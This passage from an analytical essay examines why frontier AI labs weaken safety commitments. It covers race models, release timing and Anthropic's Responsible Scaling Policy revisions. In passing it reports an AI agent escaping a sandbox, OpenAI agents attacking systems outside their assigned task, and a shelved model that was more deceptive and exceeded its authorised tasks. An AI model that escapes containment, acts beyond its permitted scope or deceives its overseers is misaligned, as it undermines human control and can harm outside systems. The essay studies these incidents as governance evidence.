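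Employees can also alert outsiders to a problem, though they may disagree with their employer about what they are free to share. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

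The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. A lab has good reasons to protect details of unreleased models, including security, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while trying to help an evaluator. But outside evaluation depends on staff being willing to discuss problems, and employees may become more cautious even if OpenAI applied its rules fairly. Three researchers also have much less leverage than 700 employees who threaten to leave at once.

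### Promises that changed under the same leaders

If loss of control were the main cause of erosion, promises would survive while the people who made them remained in charge. DeepMind fits this prediction well, and OpenAI fits it partly, because the directors who put the mission first lost their seats two years before the recapitalization removed the profit caps.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever still led OpenAI when it added the capped-profit company in 2019. Altman was in charge when OpenAI published its Charter, and he wrote the 2026 principles that left out the Charter's most unusual promise. Sundar Pichai was Google's chief executive when it adopted its pledge on weapons in 2018 and when it removed the pledge in 2025. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held a majority of the shareholder votes throughout.

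Anthropic's case is even harder to explain this way. The same founders ran the company when it made the pause commitment and when it made that commitment conditional in February 2026. By then the trust had the right to elect most of the board. The commitment changed even though neither the founders nor the trust had lost any formal power.

Without public evidence of an ultimatum behind Anthropic's change, the simpler reading is that the founders still had the power to keep the promise and decided not to. They may have kept their votes and still lost practical control to investors, staff or suppliers, but that should have left some evidence comparable to the staff letter and Microsoft's offer at OpenAI in 2023.

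## How competition between labs weakens promises of caution

Leaders with full control of their lab can still drop a promise of caution if they expect a rival to take advantage of the delay. The strength of this incentive depends on how much a lab gains by rushing while its rival holds back.

### Two games

Suppose two labs each choose whether to be careful or to rush. The table gives one lab's payoff, which stands for everything that lab cares about, including profit, influence and safety.

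| This lab's choice | If the other lab is careful | If the other lab rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 0 |
| Rush, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Rush, in a stag hunt | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by rushing, whatever the other lab does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other lab is cautious, and 1 instead of 0 if the other lab rushes. Both labs therefore rush and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had been cautious.

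The stag hunt differs only in that a lab that rushes alone gets a lower payoff of 2, perhaps because a hasty launch would damage its own business. Each lab now prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do. If a lab thinks the other will be careful with probability p, being careful is worth 3p on average and rushing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so being careful is better when p is above one half.

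In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by rushing even when it knows its rival is being careful, so getting both labs to be careful requires changing the payoffs. If a regulator imposed a fine of 1.5 on each lab that rushed, a lone rusher would get 2.5 and two rushing labs would get −0.5 each, so each lab would always do better by being careful. In a stag hunt, no fine is necessary, but each lab must be able to check that the other is keeping its word.

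The difference is less sharp when the game is repeated. Suppose the labs play the prisoner's dilemma many times, and each is careful until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. A lab that rushes first gains 1 once and loses 2 in each round after that, so it does better by staying careful if the chance of another round is above one third. Verification then helps in a prisoner's dilemma too, since labs can punish only the rushing they can see. But a lab that expects the next model to decide the race permanently has little reason to fear punishment later.

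*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, lists five conditions that help labs avoid the worst outcome. They correspond closely to the numbers above: trust that the other lab will be careful, a large gain if both are careful, a small loss for a careful lab whose rival rushes, a small advantage for a lab that rushes alone, and a large shared loss if everyone rushes. The last condition can change the game by itself. If two rushing labs each got −1 because they were likely to cause a catastrophe, a lab whose rival rushed would do better to stay careful and get 0.

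People who favour racing usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains. The paper argues that racing raises several risks, that its benefits may be smaller than its supporters think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race.

### A model with many teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

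A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety, s, by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

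Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 1, meaning that a team can gain as much by abandoning safety as separates the strongest possible team from the weakest:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
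|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", more teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk of disaster. However, extra teams can lower the risk if capability matters much more than safety and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety. The risk also falls as μ, the importance of capability relative to safety in deciding who wins, increases. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 4, the risk falls to 0% if teams know no one's capability, 8% if each knows only its own, and 23% if they know everyone's.

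In a model of an AI race, teams surprisingly take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between the teams. A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.3 when enmity is at its maximum of 1.

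The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because the model has one race and one winner, while real labs make many releases and share a market. It fits a final sprint to AGI better than an ordinary product launch. But it helps explain the purpose of some founding commitments. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI was, in effect, a promise to set e to zero towards that project, which would have removed the reason to cut safety.

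The profit cap may have had a similar but weaker effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study firms that promise to give away much of any enormous profit. A lab that expects to keep less of the profit has less reason to take risks for it, although OpenAI owed any profit above the cap to its own nonprofit.

Later models divide the race into rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe development is slower and more expensive, but a developer that skips precautions more often is more likely to suffer a setback. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that the public finds out about unsafe development and refuses to adopt the product. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if a lab that rushed alone got nothing when exposed, it would prefer to be careful once the chance of exposure exceeded one in four.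 If both labs were rushing, neither would have a reason to stop on its own, so this risk of exposure turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants behaved much as these models suggest. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The participants had far less at stake than a lab does, but if labs behave the same way, they are likely to cut back on caution most when a rival overtakes them.

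### What labs did when rivals moved

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper described a Google presentation that included plans to "recalibrate" the risk the company would accept and a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether products were fair and ethical. This is unusually direct evidence that competition from ChatGPT led Google to plan faster reviews. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public on 21 March. Bloomberg reported in April that one employee who tested Bard before the launch had called it "a pathological liar".

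Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, it wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic held Claude back while it was ahead, and began to offer it to customers after ChatGPT's release, once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. I infer that competition caused the release, but Anthropic could also have reasoned that Claude would no longer speed up the race.

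Most of the evidence about safety testing comes from unnamed employees. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed the safety team's tests of GPT-4o into about a week. OpenAI launched that model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and the *Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful.

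In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, and that people familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. Both explanations could be true. A shorter test isn't necessarily worse, and the public can't tell what the testers would have found with more time.

Altman gave clearer evidence that competition affects release dates. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, he wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that "we will pull up some releases". His "code red" of December 2025 was also a response to competition, but it is weak evidence about safety.

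Rivals' launches changed when labs released products and, at least at Google, how quickly the company reviewed them. It is harder to show that competition made a particular model less safe.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

Labs have often implied that they would slow down if others did. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier development. Within the same two weeks, both also released new flagship models and filed confidentially to go public (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*).

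A lab that calls for all labs to slow down while it keeps rushing looks hypocritical, but a sincere player of the prisoner's dilemma would also do this. It prefers mutual care to mutual rushing, and it rushes until there is an agreement. An insincere lab would make the same appeal, because it gains if its rivals slow down. Actions that require a lab to give something up are therefore better evidence of sincerity than appeals.

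In early September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected labs to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Less than a week later came a plan in three steps from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
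2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The others depend on rivals or governments, and Amodei recommended coordinated pacing partly because it would buy time without giving up commercial advantage. Altman and Musk backed the call. But Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company would not carry out the rest of the plan unless the whole industry did. He also noted that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

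Amodei's promise on the day of the listing, to take as long as safety required, was less conditional. He told CNBC that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour but was choosing something like 90. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, set this beside a report from earlier that month in which METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, largely because AI was helping. Both can be true, since a lab can go twice as fast as last year and still hold back, but outsiders can measure the speedup much more easily than they can tell whether the lab is holding back.

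OpenAI's proposal was more technical. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's perplexity scores, which measure how badly a model predicts text. He wanted labs to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until researchers had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

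In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) discussed a statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same. Constantin pointed out that the statement did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

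Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure, perplexity, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, text prediction, so a limit on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they reward a model for successful answers and actions.

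Models predict text in pieces called tokens. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that Anthropic cuts each word into more tokens. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit than they are when error is measured per token. Labs could probably fix this by measuring error per character.

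The other, more serious problem is that progress might continue under a cap. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that models with published weights gain capability about half as fast as the best such models even when perplexity stays the same. If this also holds for the leading labs, which Ivanov considered far from certain, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

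Outside evaluators and a shared measure mainly let labs check whether others are keeping an agreement. That could be enough in a stag hunt, where labs would keep an agreement they could check. It would not provide penalties, which matter a great deal in a prisoner's dilemma, and only the steps that involve governments would provide those.

OpenAI gave up a small advantage by publishing the scores, since Pachocki acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer view of its position. In the Armstrong model, such openness can increase the danger when it shows rivals that they are close. But Armstrong and colleagues recognised that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Labs that already follow each other's releases closely probably have more to gain from openness.

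As of early December 2026, the labs had announced no agreed first limit. Nobody therefore knows whether OpenAI or Anthropic would stop at one.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI has slowed down at least twice without waiting for its rivals. In September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment. According to Constantin, OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

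Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

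OpenAI's decision not to release the model is evidence against the simplest form of the race explanation, in which rushing is always the better strategy. OpenAI made that decision during intense competition, a few weeks before Anthropic's listing.

There are several ways to reconcile it with a milder form. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so OpenAI's payoff from releasing it may have been less than 4. Another failure would also have been more damaging after the August incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems outside their assigned task. And OpenAI was in a fairly strong position: Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled against it in the third quarter and called Astra impressive. In the Armstrong model, a leader with a larger lead chooses more safety.

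The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The episode shows that a frontier lab will delay a release by weeks for safety, which is much easier than delaying it by a year while a rival catches up.

### Whether labs create the race they cite

A lab that blames competition for a broken promise may have helped cause that competition. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. Murgia (2026) argued in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the later split between OpenAI and Anthropic produced a race-like dynamic. ChatGPT then led Google to speed up its reviews. Each lab gave the others a reason to hurry, even though it had entered the field partly to make AI development safer.

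The formal models support this objection. In the table for the Armstrong model, going from two fully hostile teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A new lab could still reduce the risk if it were much more careful than the others or willing to let them win. The founding commitments promised both qualities, so a lab that drops those commitments also weakens its case for having entered the race.

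The number of AGI projects is weak support for the defence that the race would have happened anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But most of those programmes never came near the frontier, and the count is little help in estimating how fast the leaders would have moved without ChatGPT or Claude. A more convincing defence is that no single lab can now end the race, even if it helped to start it. This may justify a lab in staying in the race, but it doesn't justify every release date it chooses.

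In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but observed that Amodei's own company was winning the race. Karpf doubted that the industry should regulate itself and argued that regulation shapes what markets reward. Rivals have the most reason to distrust appeals for restraint when they come from the leading lab, but a government could make rushing less profitable for every lab at once, including the leader.

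## How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional on its rivals

Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026 and gave its competitors as the main reason. It published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and the promise had begun to depend on rivals well before the February change made the news.

### The promise and its exceptions

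In its 2023 policy, Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Some safeguards were security measures to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, and others limited what users could do with the model. Anthropic promised not to train or release a model until the safeguards for its level were in place, a kind of promise that policy researchers call an "if-then commitment".

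Anthropic allowed itself to loosen these restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example, which GovAI quotes, was "a clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless someone stopped it. The example also assumed that AI could help with the defence. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have fit this example.

In version 2.0, on 15 October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception in a footnote. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception no longer required a malicious developer or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards, it would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

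Few readers would have noticed the wider exception. The changelog reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the most notable changes of October 2024 under eleven headings, and none of them mentions it. Seven months after that change, the opening lines of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

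Anthropic also changed the safeguards themselves, for reasons unrelated to rivals. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, rather than from theft. But it made the change only eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the standard.

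### What version 3.0 made conditional

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company expected to do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

| Capability of the model | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals | What it recommends for all frontier developers |
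|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Argue convincingly that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helps expert teams make far more destructive weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses | Make the same case for well-resourced attackers |
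| Has opportunities for serious sabotage | Report on the model's capabilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors the model | Argue convincingly that the model will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automates or dramatically accelerates research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and test for misalignment | Argue convincingly that state-backed attackers, company insiders and the model itself will not cause a catastrophe |

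Anthropic had previously promised to follow some of these recommendations itself. The most expensive of these promises was probably to meet Security Level 4, a RAND Corporation standard for protecting a model's weights against theft by states. GovAI also noticed that Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks, along with its references to cyber operations, without explaining why.

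Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold in the table's last row. First, if Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing safety case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but won't necessarily delay.

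Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic seems most likely to face, in which several labs are closely matched and at least one is careless or secretive. The table compares what Anthropic promised to do at each stage if it lacked the safeguards its standards called for. The last column applies only to highly capable models.

| Situation | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
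| No rival is close | Pause | Pause | Delay while its lead is significant |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its own safeguards | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell how close or careful its rivals are | Pause | Pause | Use its best judgment |

The last row matters most in practice because labs keep much of their work secret. Under the 2024 exception, Anthropic could relax only if it knew that a rival was careless, so it had to pause if it was unsure. Since 2026, it has had to wait only if it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful, so it may continue if it is unsure.

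### Reports and goals in place of the pause

Anthropic offered more transparency in return. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks, estimating the overall risk and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argued that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, but listed ways the company could be wrong, including that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed.

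The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve these reports. The reports also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what rivals' models already pose. An outside review is mandatory only if a model is highly capable and Anthropic has redacted so much of the report that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions.

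Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as public but not "hard commitments". In October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule, it reported meeting one of these goals, which was for its automated search for weaknesses in its safeguards to do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find them (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic set that goal and also judged whether it had met it.

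### Four revisions by July

None of the next four versions restored the unconditional promise. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic stated that it could still pause when the policy did not require it, and in the current text it says it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. Anthropic described this as clarifying something that was already true. Any company can choose to pause, so this adds little to what outsiders can expect.

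Version 3.2 strengthened oversight slightly by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 mainly redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In version 3.4, on 8 July, Anthropic stopped promising its unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It instead guaranteed them to at least 200 employees, with other staff receiving a version with minimal redactions.

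The changes to the research threshold matter because Anthropic's promises to delay apply only above it. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. If compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic also added a second way to cross the threshold, which applies if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost.

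In version 3.4, Anthropic made the first route harder to satisfy. Progress must now be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Further acceleration must seem likely, whereas in version 3.1 it only had to be possible. Anthropic would also not count the threshold as crossed if AI were only keeping progress steady while other sources of progress dried up, because it wanted to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which steady progress would not indicate. This definition is sensible, but it narrows the circumstances in which Anthropic has promised to delay.

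### Karnofsky's defence

Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one lab paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The lab that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is the usual race argument, but Anthropic added that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it was changing its policy because of what it expected rivals to do.

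Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and led the rewrite, defended it at greater length. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he knows the company well but has a financial interest in it. He acknowledged that the biggest change in version 3.0 was the move away from implied promises to pause unilaterally.

Karnofsky argued that the old policy risked handing the lead to less careful developers and also created a bad incentive. Staff had a reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Anthropic's statements suggest that this was a real risk. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two research thresholds, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgment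 than it would like. Version 3.0 abolished that threshold two weeks later.

Karnofsky also thought that some of the safeguards were out of reach. Anthropic had worked hard to put its ASL-3 protections in place, and he believed that nobody could yet achieve RAND's Security Level 5, the highest standard. A promise to wait for that level of security could mean stopping for years. Even a lab without competitors would find it hard to keep a promise that required impossible security, so this argument does not depend entirely on rivals.

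He had always expected the policy to change a great deal, and had hoped that voluntary promises would lead to regulation that bound everyone. In a 2024 essay on if-then commitments, written before he joined Anthropic, he suggested that companies include "escape clauses" in case a less careful developer was close to building more capable models. His position was fairly consistent, but people who read Anthropic's description of its policy had no reason to know about his essay.

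### What the critics objected to

Many critics accepted that Anthropic would adjust the policy's safeguards, but had not expected it to abandon the link between danger and pausing. Some said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. One critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees said that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on it. It is fair to ask for this evidence, although private assurances rarely leave a record.

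The public texts support part of the complaint. GovAI found that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct the many people who took it that way. The 2025 summary described the policy's main rule accurately but left out an exception that could cancel the rule whenever a less careful rival caught up. This criticism applies more to the quiet change in 2024 than to the open rewrite in 2026.

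If Anthropic weakened its promise because of a collective action problem, it should also have pressed harder for rules that covered everyone. Karnofsky had written that sufficient regulation did not look likely. GovAI recognised the difficult political climate but thought that Anthropic's advocacy fell short of what its argument required. Nine months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development. The proposal partly answers the criticism, but it came long after Anthropic had weakened its promise.

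Amodei also defended Anthropic's wider strategy, a "Race to the Top" in which it pressures other labs to copy responsible practices by showing that they are possible. The pause commitment had been one of the best examples of this, since GovAI counted 11 other companies that adopted similar safety frameworks. But the same influence could lead those companies to weaken their promises after Anthropic weakened its own. Mowshowitz (2026) made a more basic objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that if even Anthropic's standards are far too low, encouraging others to match them does little to make up for speeding up the race.

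### Why GovAI became more positive

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, at first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, mainly because dropping the pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it. They valued the Roadmap's concrete goals and the Risk Reports, especially their coverage of internal models. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

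Williams and Freund mainly argued that Anthropic had only three options if it could not build the safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind, or drop the promise and explain why. It could also formally keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred honesty about the constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not follow.

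This is convincing if Anthropic was never going to pause, as Williams and Freund already suspected. But a promise that a lab might break can still be useful, because breaking it publicly would damage the lab's reputation and attract regulators' attention. Williams and Freund recognised this, and doubted that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk would provoke the same reaction. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals. They approved of the replacement as better than they had expected, but their approval depended on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies responded.

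### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a competitor clause, under which OpenAI may lower its safety requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

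The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as rivals behave worse, because one more poorly protected model then makes less difference. The requirement to stay more protective than rivals is a better limit. If two labs both followed it, they could not push each other into weaker protections, because the less careful lab would not be allowed to relax its own.

Google DeepMind was much vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they would do society little good unless all relevant developers adopted them, and it warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others followed. It set no specific trigger and did not promise to stay ahead of the least careful lab. Anthropic's version 3.0 also treats demanding safeguards as an industry-wide matter, but Anthropic is more explicit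 about when it would delay and when it would try to match a competitor's better practice.

All three labs adopted a broad competitor clause between October 2024 and April 2025. Race dynamics would predict this, but it is weaker evidence of a race than it looks, because safety researchers had recommended such clauses and the labs read one another's frameworks closely.

### The first test of the new policy

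On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not think its latest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by July, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. Outsiders cannot easily check either judgment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

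Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, which supports Karnofsky's claim that a lab will be more candid when candour has milder consequences. But the consequences were milder because crossing the threshold no longer triggered an automatic pause. Anthropic was still evaluating what the declaration implied, and it is unclear whether either promise to delay applied. The promise for a lab in the lead probably did not, since Amodei wrote later that month that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

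Amodei made that remark while announcing that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the weights and improve alignment. If rivals are three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half the lead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, although rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption could also have affected the price.

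The delay is good evidence that Anthropic can pause alone, at least briefly, in a close race. But Anthropic chose when to start the delay and will choose when to end it, whereas under the 2023 promise both would have depended on whether its safeguards were ready. Amodei also proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own. The difference roughly indicates how much of Anthropic's caution depends on other labs doing the same.

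### How far competition explains the change

Anthropic gave up its pause commitment in 2026 by amending it, not by breaching it. Its 2024 review of its own compliance had found only minor lapses, such as tests finished three days late. A less visible amendment in 2024 was the first to let an ordinary rival's conduct weaken the promise.

Competition explains why both amendments made Anthropic's caution depend on what other labs did, but it explains the timing of the second less well. Anthropic did not point to a rival that had forced it to make the change, and the 2024 exception already allowed it to continue if a careless competitor caught up. The exception did not cover cases where Anthropic reached a threshold first or could not tell what its rivals were doing, and the required safeguards were years away. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed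 a threshold, which suggests that it gave up the promise partly because it might soon have to keep it.

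## Why early promises weaken as the stakes rise

A lab can lose the will to keep a promise even if its leaders stay the same and no new rival appears, because keeping the promise can seem easy when it is made and much harder when the time comes to act on it. Economists first studied this problem in people and governments. A promise can also fail because keeping it comes to hurt the lab more than the penalty for breaking it would, or because the people who made it have left.

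### Plans that a later self will not follow

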